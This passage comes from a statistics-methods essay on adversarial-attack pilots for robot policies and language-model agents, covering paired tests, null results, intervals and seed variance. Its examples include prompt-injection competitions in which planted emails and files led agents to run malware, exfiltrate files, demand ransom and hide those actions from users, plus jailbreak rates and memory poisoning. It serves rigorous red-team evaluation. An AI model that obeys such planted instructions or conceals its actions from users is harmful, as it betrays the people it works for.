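| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

Six changes in the right direction are enough for p to fall below 0.05 if there are none in the wrong direction, but eight are needed if there is one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through this eight-to-one case for two methods tested on 20 problems, and ignores the 11 problems on which the methods agree.

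The test ignores pairs that agree, so five changes in ten pairs give the same p as five in a thousand, although the first is a drop of 50 percentage points and the second is a drop of only 0.5. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, therefore reports the discordant counts alongside p to show readers how few episodes a difference may rest on. It uses the exact form of the test throughout because the common approximation is unreliable when discordant pairs are few.

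The p of 0.0625 is much larger than the 0.5% worked out above for the same five failures because the two calculations use different information. The 0.5% relies on ten clean repeats that agreed and on the highest noise floor they allow. McNemar's test makes no assumption about the noise floor, so it has to allow for a policy whose outcomes change constantly. The test is therefore safer when a team has no clean repeats, but rather weak when it has them.

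If clean runs repeat perfectly, one discordant pair proves that the input change had an effect in that state, even though p is 1.00 in the top row of the table. McNemar's test checks whether outcomes changed more often in one direction than the other, and an input change can alter many outcomes about equally in both directions. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* compares robots that face six disturbances one at a time with the same robots facing all six at once. For one model, 54 of 400 matched cases (13.50%) passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while 55 (13.75%) did the reverse. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the overall success rate moved by only 0.25 percentage points. An attack paper with similar results would have reported no effect if it gave only success rates, whereas the two counts show that many outcomes changed.

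### What the test assumes

The fair-coin assumption depends on how the team ran the pairs. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such tests. If a treatment has no effect, the treated member of a pair would have had the same outcome without it, so any difference within the pair must come from something else. Random assignment makes that other factor equally likely to favour either side. On a physical robot, the team can toss a coin for each state to decide whether the clean or the attacked run goes first. The order matters because conditions change. The light at Cowling's front camera, for example, ranged from 117 to 394 lux across his main comparison. If a team does all its clean runs in the morning and all its attacked runs in the evening, the test can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the light.

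The episodes must also be paired correctly. Islam gives an invented example with 40 pairs. Correct pairing, by initial state, gives 10 discordant pairs, split eight to two, and a p-value of 0.109. Pairing by episode number after the simulator has mixed up the states gives 16 discordant pairs, all in one direction, and a p-value of 0.00003.

The pairs must be independent of each other. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran three pairs for each seed, and the seed fixes the scene. It warns that McNemar's test treats the three pairs as independent and may therefore give p-values that are too small, so it relies instead on intervals that keep each seed's repeats together.

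A team whose attack is only supposed to cause failures might prefer a one-sided test, which would halve the invented pilot's p-value to 0.031. This is legitimate only if the team wrote down the choice before the runs, because choosing the test afterwards is just a way to get the p-value under 0.05.

Even a very small p-value applies only to the states, checkpoint, attack and seed that the team used. Adding seeds doesn't necessarily add states. For example, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs robot models under three seeds but uses the same test configurations each time. The three seeds show only how much the simulator and the policy vary on those configurations.

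### A random change of the same size

A policy that fails under almost any disturbance will also fail under attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) added image noise to a robot's camera view. The average failure rate was 48% with Gaussian noise, which looks like faint grain, and 85% with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The same study's optimized patch on the robot's arm reached 100%, but because random noise also caused so many failures, a high failure rate is poor evidence that the design of an attack matters.

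The control for an attack is a random change made under the same limits. *BadWAM* (2026), which attacks robot models that predict future images as well as actions, allows each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount. Its optimized attacks are consistently stronger than random changes within that limit, which rules out the explanation that any change of that size would be as effective. But the difference could still arise because an attack can keep pushing the arm in the same direction, while fresh noise in every image may push it one way and then the other, so that the errors partly cancel.

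Wu and colleagues tested that explanation too. They showed a robot policy an adversarial patch for a short time, removed it, and recorded whether the policy could still finish the task. One control used a patch of the same size in the same place with random content. Another added random errors to the robot's movements, as large as the errors the attack caused. A third kept those errors pointing in one direction. After five short sequences of movements, about two seconds, the results for 69 matched episodes were:

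| What the robot went through before the patch came off | Episodes it could still complete |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% |
| Errors of the same size in random directions | 89.9% |
| Errors of the same size in one fixed direction | 87.0% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% |

Wu and colleagues have good grounds to blame the patch's content for the damage, because covering part of the image, the size of the errors and a steady push each explain very little of it.

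For an agent that reads text, the equivalent control is harmless text of the same length in the same place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed tests of an agent's history include a similar control, which uses inert content with the same number of tokens and turns.

Suppose that in the invented pilot, a random change of the same size makes the policy fail in four of the same five states and changes no other outcome. The team could still say that changing the input breaks the policy. But the attack and the random change would differ in only one state, and with one discordant pair p is 1. Adding a random change and a clean repeat for each state takes the pilot from 20 rollouts to 40, which is still small, and I expect few other additions would be more useful per rollout.

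### Is the success label right?

Five changed outcomes depend on ten labels, and a person can check ten recordings in a few minutes. Borderline cases are common on real robots. Cowling counts a run as a success only if the ball is in the basket within 30 seconds, so a robot still holding the ball over the basket at 30 seconds counts as a failure. An attack that only slows the arm would score as well as one that makes it drop the ball. Cowling also compared the operator's scores with the recordings afterwards, a check that few studies of physical robots report.

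The team should check all twenty runs, including the pairs whose outcome didn't change. If it reviews only the changed pairs, it will correct mistakes that created a change but miss any that hid one. Reviewers shouldn't be told which runs were under attack, though the recordings may reveal it.

### Task failure and the attacker's goal

An attack can make a robot fail without giving the attacker control over what it does instead. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore report three rates: how often the robot fails its original task, how often it reaches the attacker's target, and how often both happen under an edit that keeps to the rules. For OpenVLA, these are 94.6%, 93.2% and 91.8%. The first and last rates are close, so most of the attacks in their tests that made the robot fail also sent it to the attacker's target, which the failure rate alone could not have shown.

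Before each search for an attack, the researchers check that the attacker's goal is feasible. They pick a target that the scene allows, such as the plate, and run the policy from the same initial state with a plain instruction to do that task. They search for an attack only if the policy succeeds at this and also completes its original task in a clean run. They then run the finished attack from that state to confirm the result. The robot models reached the attacker's target on a plain instruction in 69.4% to 94.8% of cases, so the weakest model failed almost a third of the time. A failed attack in those cases would not have shown that the model was robust, because the model failed at the task even when instructed to do it.

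If the cases that failed these checks are counted too, the results for the four task suites imply that the attack on OpenVLA worked in at most about 64% of cases, not 91.8%.

Reaching the attacker's chosen goal is also much stronger evidence than causing a failure, because it rarely happens by accident. Suppose again that 2% of clean repeats fail, and that one in fifty of those failures leaves the bowl on the plate. Ten clean runs would include at least one failure 18% of the time, but would include one that leaves the bowl on the plate only about 0.4% of the time. One attacked run that puts the bowl on the plate can therefore be more convincing than several that drop it.

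This holds only if the team named the plate as the target before the run. A team that chooses the target after watching the run can say the attacker's goal was wherever the dropped bowl landed. Puthumanaillam and colleagues fix each target before the search begins and do not use the results of candidate attacks to choose it.

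## What does it mean when the pilot finds nothing?

Suppose the team from the invented pilot tries a second attack from two new states, and the robot completes its task both times. An attack that works on half of all states would give this result one time in four, so the team has learned very little. Researchers call a result with no successful attacks a null, and what it can rule out depends mostly on the number of independent cases tested.

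### The upper limit after zero successes

Let p be the share of cases on which the attack works, and let the team draw n cases independently from the population. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of showing no success, so the chance of a null is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher success rate would have produced a null less than one time in 20.

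| Independent cases, no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The last column uses a shortcut that medical researchers apply to side effects that nobody in a trial has had. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is close to 3/n. The shortcut works well for about 30 or more cases but is useless for one or two.

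Two null results alone don't exclude a true rate of 78%, though a rate that high is unlikely for most attacks. This upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate.

The count n includes only cases where the attack could have succeeded. If the attack's goal is to make the task fail, a state where the clean run also fails doesn't count. The original pilot had one such state among its ten, so a null result would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 28%, not 26%. Repeats of a repeatable policy from one state don't add cases either, so ten repeats leave the upper limit for the population near 95%.

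### The chance of seeing a success

A team planning a pilot can use the same formula to choose the number of cases. If an attack works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With two cases, the team has a 75% chance of seeing a success from an attack that works half the time, but only a 19% chance if the attack works 10% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the 10% attack succeed takes 29 cases.

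For a rate of 1%, the number is 299, which Kaur (2026) also gives for safety tests of language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur weighs a null by comparing its probability under two hypotheses. If a team thinks its attack is equally likely to work on half of all cases or on none, two nulls are four times as probable if the attack never works. The team should then lower the chance that the attack works from 50% to 20%. If the alternative is an attack that works on 10% of cases, two nulls lower that chance only from 50% to 45%.

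A null result from a large sample can be strong evidence. In Kaur's calculations, 520 prompts without a harmful answer favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

### Did the attack reach the policy?

Some runs without a success shouldn't be counted as nulls. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing language-model agents, warns that a delivery failure or a timeout, in which the test software stops before there is an outcome, doesn't show that the agent resisted. If the planted email failed to load in three of ten runs, the team has only seven cases, and the upper limit on the attack's success rate rises from 26% to 35%. A robot that uses up its allotted time is a different case, because it has failed its task, which may be what the attacker wanted.

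*GreyZone* counts a leak only if there is evidence that the data reached somebody who shouldn't have it, so an agent's claim to have leaked data isn't enough. An agent's claim to have ignored an instruction doesn't prove that it did nothing, either. In both cases, the team has to check the logs or the state of the environment.

### Four explanations

Once the team has removed the faulty runs, a null still has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

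| Explanation | What is true | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | Attacks of this kind rarely work on this policy, even after a good search | Strong searches that break similar policies and fail on this one |
| Weak search | A better attack exists, but the search missed it | More searches, other methods, and a trial on a policy with a known weakness |
| Rare effect | The attack works, but on few cases or few attempts | More independent cases, and repeats if the policy is random |
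| Deterministic decoding | The attack makes a bad output more probable, but not the most probable | Sampling at the temperature used in practice, or recorded probabilities |

A team can conclude that the policy is robust only after showing that the other three explanations are unlikely, and a pilot of one or two runs can't show that.

### Failed first attempts

CAISI's experiment of January 2025, in which the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25, gives an idea of how often a single failed attempt is misleading. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, so its success rates are now history. The five planted tasks were to:

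- send a harmless email to a stranger
- pass on a two-factor login code
- download and run a malicious program
- send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom

Some of these attacks worked much more often than others. The malicious program had a high success rate, and the theft of files had a low one.

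On average, the first attempt failed in about 43% of cases. This includes 23% where a later attempt succeeded, so calling a case safe after one failed attempt would have been wrong more often than right. In the other 20%, all 25 attempts failed, so some cases were much harder than others. Even for these cases, the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 11%.

### 272,000 attempts by people

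*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of newer models. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents built on 13 models had to read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also kept it out of its final message to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

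If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had been an independent draw with a 0.5% chance, a pilot of ten attempts would have found nothing 95% of the time. But the attempts were not independent draws:

- **People chose their targets.** They could switch between models and scenarios at will, and a small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes.
- **People learned.** They watched the agent's response and adjusted the next attempt, so somebody's hundredth attempt was not a repeat of the first.
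- **Successful attacks spread.** One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.
- **Participants decided what the judges scored.** They asked for a verdict on 67,634 attempts. The other 204,000 or so count as failures, although nobody judged them.

Each attack also got only one verdict per model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A single run can therefore fail even when the same attack has already succeeded on that model and task.

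The attempts depended on one another, so the success rates are much less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The published 95% interval for tool-using agents is 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts, but all the attempts came from 464 people.

The rule of three also fails when attempts are not independent. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. It received about 12,000 attempts, which would be about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If 324 independent attempts all failed, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be below 1%. If most of the attempts were variations on a few dozen ideas, the real limit is several times higher. The same applies to an automated search that tries hundreds of small edits to one sentence.

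### A weak search

A pilot may find nothing because its attacks are weak. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded on 11% of tasks against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, a pilot with two independent cases would find nothing 79% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of user tasks and tested them on others, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so the low rate was due to the earlier attacks.

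The result of an automated search also depends on where the search starts. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied policies that steer four agents across a small grid, each seeing only the squares around it. One of the attacks starts with a random change to what an agent observes and improves it in ten small steps. A search like this can get stuck at a change that no small step improves, even when a much better one exists.

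Ahmed therefore repeated the search from five random starts in each of 30 episodes and reported the lowest success rate. The rates were 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start, and the ranking of the three policies didn't change. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since the lowest of five noisy results tends to be below a typical one even if no start is better than the others.

The choice of attack made far more difference than the number of starts. Without an attack, agents under the unprotected policy reached their goals 95.8% of the time. The ten-step attack with five starts reduced this to 72.5%, while a simpler attack that takes one large step within the same limit reduced it to 2.5%. A team that tried only the ten-step attack would have thought this policy fairly robust, no matter how many starts it used.

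Luck in the search also limits what extra cases can do. Write s for the chance that one search finds a working attack, and p for the share of cases on which such an attack works. If a search that fails produces an attack that never works, then

chance of a null = (1 − s) + s(1 − p)^n

If a search has a 50% chance of finding a working attack, and a working attack succeeds on 50% of test cases, a pilot that tests one search on ten cases will find nothing about 50% of the time. Adding cases can't bring that below 50%. Testing two searches on five cases each takes the same number of test runs, but finds nothing only 27% of the time.

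A trial on a policy with a known weakness can show whether the search works at all. If the search fails there too, its failure on the new policy means little. But the known policy shouldn't be too easy to break, because a search that succeeds only against weak policies is a poor test of a strong one. In the competition, none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

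Kaur makes a related point with invented rates. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The weight of a null result therefore depends on how the attack's success rates on vulnerable and robust policies compare, and one rate alone isn't enough to determine it.

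### What greedy decoding can hide

An attack might raise the probability of a disastrous action from 1% to 40%, leaving the correct action at 60%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable action, so the policy would still act correctly every time, and even a hundred runs would show no effect. If the policy instead sampled its actions at temperature 1, it would take the disastrous action in about 40% of runs.

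Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemic against deterministic decoding, that tests with one fixed output per prompt underestimate rare but dangerous behaviour. An output with a 1% chance of appearing on each draw has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent draws. Under greedy decoding, the extra draws add almost no information, because only numerical rounding can make them differ.

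Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured how much difference this makes. They sent 100 harmful requests, 100 times each, to chat models with a defence called SAGE, which tells the model to check a request before answering it. The table shows how many of the 100 requests got a harmful answer at least once.

| Model | Defence | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
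| Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | 12 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 97 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | 59 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 96 | 83 |

With SAGE, Gemma-2-9B gave no harmful answer in 99.8% of draws at temperature 1. A pilot that drew one answer for each of the 100 requests would have had about a 79% chance of finding nothing, even though 12 of the requests were breakable.

The 12 breakable requests rest on only about 23 harmful answers in 10,000, as scored by a judge model. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 500, its errors alone would produce 20. Judge error is a much less likely explanation for the drop from 59 to 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the defence, the number of breakable requests fell by 100% for Gemma and 73% for Llama, compared with 24% and 14% without it. This is probably because SAGE has the model judge the request and answer it in the same response, so each new response sampled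 at temperature 1 is another chance for the check to fail.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in an early version of their software, one of their attacks sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which amounted to "one attempt replicated". Each response looked normal, so reading the responses didn't reveal the fault. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of draws. In their main tests at temperature 1, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault, because a filter that blocks every request returns the same refusal each time.

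If the policy will also use greedy decoding in practice, the outputs that greedy decoding hides matter much less, and temperature 0 is the right setting for the test. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate an attack. If the attack raises the probability of a bad action to 51%, a greedy policy takes that action every time, but a sampling policy takes it only about half the time. Saving the probabilities at each step reveals both hidden and exaggerated effects. For example, a rise from 1% to 40% shows that the attack has a strong effect, even though the outcome under greedy decoding hasn't changed.

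### When to drop an attack

Before the pilot, the team should choose the lowest success rate that would make the attack worth pursuing, and the highest risk it will accept of missing an attack that good. These two numbers determine how many cases the pilot needs.

| Lowest success rate worth pursuing | Cases for a 20% chance of missing it | Cases for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 |
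| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

The team can then drop the attack if none of these cases shows a success, provided that:

1. the attack reached the policy in every case that counts;
2. the cases are independent draws from the population of interest;
3. the policy chose its outputs as it will in practice;
4. the same search has broken a policy of similar strength.

The counts in the table apply to one finished attack. To justify giving up on a whole method, a team also needs to run several searches. It has to fix the number of cases before the runs begin, because adding more after seeing the results changes the error rates.

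By this rule, two null results justify dropping an attack only if the team doesn't care about success rates below 78%. Most teams would be glad to have an attack that works 20% of the time, but testing such an attack on two cases would produce no successes 64% of the time.

Whether a larger pilot is worth the money depends on what a missed attack costs. Let π be the chance, before the pilot, that the attack works at rate p, and let V be the cost of wrongly dropping it, measured in rollouts. Each case takes a clean run and an attacked run, so

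expected cost = 2n + π × V × (1 − p)^n

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attack works on 10% of cases, and wrongly dropping it would lose the team 500 rollouts. The expected loss, including the rollouts used by the pilot, is 85 rollouts with two cases, about 51 with 16, and about 63 with 29. Sixteen cases is the best of these choices, even though a pilot of that size misses a working attack 19% of the time. If wrongly dropping the attack lost only 50 rollouts, a pilot of any size would use more rollouts than it saved on average.

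Teams easily underestimate V because they rarely find out that they dropped a good attack. If a team keeps a useless attack, the larger study will probably show that it doesn't work, and the team will have wasted the effort of running it. A dropped attack gets no further test, so if the team is checking its own robot before release, the weakness stays in the robot until somebody else finds it.

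## Why can one or two seeds not measure the size of the effect?

In the invented pilot, a few clean repeats could show that the attack caused most of the drop, but 50 percentage points would still be a poor estimate of the effect's size. This is because ten states give only a rough estimate of any percentage, and all ten runs under attack shared one trained checkpoint, one attack and one seed for the policy's outputs.

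### Intervals for a handful of cases

Suppose that x of n independent cases change outcome. A 95% interval for the true rate is a range from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of studies. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, finds its two ends directly from the binomial distribution. At the lower end, the chance of x or more changes is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of x or fewer is 2.5%. With one change in one case, the chance is simply p, so the lower end is 2.5%. With two in two it is p², so the lower end is √0.025, or 16%. (The upper limits for a null result in the previous section put the whole 5% at one end.)

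| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |

The normal approximation is the formula in most introductory courses:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share. It treats the share as if it followed a bell curve, and it estimates the width of that curve from the share itself. When every case has the same outcome, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so a single successful attack appears to prove a success rate of exactly 100%. For nine in ten, the upper end is above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In larger samples the choice of formula matters little.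 *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works through a case with 264 successes in 300, for which the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2% and the normal approximation gives about half a point more at each end.

Wilson's method also uses a bell curve, but tests each possible rate p with that rate's own standard error. It keeps p if

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

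The resulting interval always has some width and stays between 0% and 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, because the Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary.

With only one or two cases, though, the extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is worth having. Suppose an attack works on 20% of cases. One run then succeeds one time in five, and whenever it does, the Wilson interval of 21% to 100% misses the true rate. The Wilson interval therefore covers the true rate 80% of the time instead of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, although the interval from one run is so wide that it is nearly useless.

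In the invented pilot, the attack turned five of ten states into failures, so it could do the same to anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of all states. The drop in the success rate is a little less certain, because it also depends on how many states go from failure to success. None of the ten did, but ten states are too few to rule out a few such changes among all states.

### The error that more rollouts don't reduce

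These intervals account only for random variation in which states the team sampled, not for variation in the attacker's search or the policy's training.

Take the attacker's search. A team runs it with S different seeds, gets S attacks, and tries each attack in m rollouts from freshly drawn states. For the average success rate over all the rollouts,

variance of the average = V_seed / S + V_run / (S × m)

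V_seed, the between-seed variance, measures how much the true success rate differs from one attack to another. V_run measures how much outcomes vary between rollouts of the same attack. As in the earlier formula for states and repeats, more rollouts per seed shrink only the V_run term.

Suppose that attacks from this search succeed 50% of the time on average, and that their true success rates have a standard deviation of 16 points. If the team tests a single attack in 1,000 rollouts, it can estimate that attack's success rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. But if the team uses the same result to estimate the average success rate of attacks from the search, the standard error is 16 points, and another 100,000 rollouts of the same attack would hardly reduce it.

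With one seed, the team can estimate V_run from the 1,000 outcomes, but it cannot estimate V_seed because it has only one success rate. V_seed could be zero or very large, and the data would not show which. An error bar calculated from the rollouts leaves out V_seed, so it narrows as the team adds rollouts, while the real error stays almost the same.

Pairing can remove part of this variation. If the clean and attacked runs use the same checkpoint, a checkpoint that is bad at the task will do badly in both, and some of the difference between checkpoints cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states that this works only if the two results under the same seed are positively correlated. If they are uncorrelated, pairing neither helps nor hurts. Pairing can't remove variation due to luck in the attacker's search, because the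 clean runs don't involve the search. It also can't remove variation in how much the attack damages different checkpoints.

### Two seeds

A second seed makes it possible to calculate a spread, but the answer is almost worthless. Suppose an attack lowers the success rate by 30 points under one training seed and by 40 under another. The mean drop is 35 points, the standard deviation is 7.1, and the standard error of the mean is 5. With so few values, the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from the t distribution, which allows for a badly estimated standard deviation. For two seeds it is 12.7, where a large sample would need only 1.96:

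35 ± 12.7 × 5, or about −29 to 99 points

If the policy succeeds in 90% of clean runs, an attack can lower its success rate by at most 90 percentage points or raise it by at most 10. The interval therefore contains every possible effect, including no effect.

The width of the interval also depends on luck. Drops of 34 and 36 points would have given an interval of 22 to 48, and two equal drops would have given an interval of zero width. Close agreement between two seeds isn't reassuring, because even if the true standard deviation between seeds is 15 points, two seeds will land within two points of each other about 7.5% of the time.

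The 10-point difference in the example might not come from the seeds. If the team ran ten pairs per seed, the choice of states alone gives each drop a standard error of about 15 points, so two tests of the same checkpoint could easily differ by 10 points.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean | True standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 observed SDs | 0.45 to 32 times the observed SD |
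| 3 | ± 2.5 observed SDs | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | ± 1.2 observed SDs | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | ± 0.7 observed SDs | 0.69 to 1.8 times |

The right-hand column uses the chi-squared distribution and, like the t interval, assumes that results across seeds follow a bell curve. If two seeds give an observed standard deviation of 7.1 points, the interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3 to 226 points, and the upper limit is far more than any success rate can vary. A third seed narrows the interval far more than any later one, but even five seeds are few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two sets of five seeds from the same algorithm can look as if they came from different algorithms.

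### What fifty rollouts on one seed are worth

Rollouts that share a seed tend to have similar results, because they share whatever was lucky or unlucky about it. The intraclass correlation ρ measures the similarity. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which applies it to repeated runs of agents, defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups of runs:

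ρ = V_seed / (V_seed + V_run)

ρ ranges from 0, where the seed makes no difference, to 1, where all rollouts under a seed end the same way. A simple estimate of V_seed is the variance of the seeds' average results minus V_run / m, the part of that variance that comes from noise within each seed.

With S seeds and m rollouts each, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent rollouts that would give the same precision, is

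S × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. For one seed, 50 rollouts and a correlation of 0.1, it is 5.9, so the 50 rollouts give about as much information as 8.5 independent ones. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it cannot exceed 10 however many rollouts are run on that seed.

| Runs | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 50% success rate |
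|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 10 rollouts | 5.3 | 21.8 points |
| 1 seed, 50 rollouts | 8.5 | 17.2 points |
| 1 seed, 1,000 rollouts | 9.9 | 15.9 points |
| 2 seeds, 25 rollouts each | 14.7 | 13.0 points |
| 5 seeds, 10 rollouts each | 26.3 | 9.7 points |
| 50 seeds, 1 rollout each | 50 | 7.1 points |

Fifty rollouts spread over five seeds measure the size of the effect better than a thousand rollouts on one seed. But each new seed may require a whole training run or search, so the best balance between seeds and rollouts depends on how much compute each takes, and the plan for the larger study has to account for this.

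The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a store of notes and add their own answers to it. About nine in ten of the starting notes were false. Each of three seeds fixed the topic and the planted falsehood, and five models ran under each seed. The store ended up mostly true in 8 of the 15 runs and mostly false in the other 7.

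Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 44 new seeds, for 220 runs. In these runs, 39 stores ended up mostly true, 173 mostly false and 8 in between. The share that ended mostly false was 79%, up from 47% in the original 15 runs. If those 15 runs had been independent, the exact 95% interval for the original share would have been 21% to 73%, which excludes 79%. But the researchers estimated that the 15 runs were worth about four independent observations. If two of four observations were mostly false, the interval would be 7% to 93%, which includes 79%.

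The other finding from those 15 runs, that stores usually ended near one extreme or the other, held up. None of the first 15 ended in the middle range, and only 3.6% of the 220 did. Three seeds were enough to find this pattern but not to measure how often each outcome occurred.

Three seeds were also too few to show how much the seed mattered. In a version of the experiment that added some verified notes, Chen and colleagues estimated from three seeds that the seed accounted for 2.0% of the variance in the final share of false notes. The estimate was 68.8% with nine seeds and 67.6% with 53. At 68.8%, the design effect for five runs per seed is 3.75, so five runs on one seed give about as much information as 1.33 independent runs. When they compared two conditions under the same seeds, the design effect was only 1.14 to 1.47, as expected from pairing if most of the seed's influence is common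 to both conditions.

### Training seeds on a physical arm

Cowling's study of a low-cost robot arm shows how large these differences can be between copies of the same policy. He trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of putting the ball in the basket. Training runs with the same policy type and number of demonstrations used the same data and settings, so the seeds changed only the randomness in training. He then tested each checkpoint, without any adversarial attack, in blocks of ten rollouts, one from each of his ten fixed placements.

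Four checkpoints of SmolVLA, a compact robot model, trained on 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of ten rollouts. The choice of checkpoint would limit how large a drop an attack could cause. An attack that makes every rollout fail would lower the success rate by 90 percentage points on the best checkpoint and by 30 on the two worst. With one training seed, a team could report either figure for the same attack on the same type of policy.

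This was one of the cases where the seeds differed most, and part of the difference is chance. Cowling tested twelve checkpoints twice on the same ten placements, and 40 of the 120 placements changed outcome. If each outcome had been an independent draw at the checkpoint's average success rate, about 44 would have changed. A placement's result therefore does little to predict the next attempt there. Cowling calculates that two blocks of ten must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

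To separate the effect of the seeds from this noise, he divided the spread between blocks by the spread expected from independent rollouts. A ratio of 1 means no extra variation. With ten rollouts per block, the ratio is roughly 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between rollouts in the same block, so it gives a rough estimate of ρ for each type of policy.

| Policy | Spread between checkpoints, relative to chance | Implied ρ | Most that one seed can be worth |
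|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 30 rollouts |
| ACT | 1.4 | 0.04 | 23 rollouts |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 | 0.07 | 15 rollouts |
| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 | 0.22 | 4.5 rollouts |

Only Diffusion Policy, which generates movements from noise, has a ratio significantly greater than 1 at the 5% level. For π0.5 and ACT, the true correlation could be zero or several times the value in the table.

With 100 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy seed scored 6 out of 10 and the other scored 0, then 0 again on a second test. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 and the second scored 7. Six days later, the checkpoint that had scored 7 scored 2. Repeat tests of the same Diffusion Policy checkpoint varied about 2.2 times as much as expected by chance, so the training seed can't be the only cause of the differences in scores. Rollouts in a block also share the same day, lighting and equipment state,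 any of which can make their results similar. A team that runs its whole pilot in one afternoon samples each of these conditions only once.

### One run with sixteen findings

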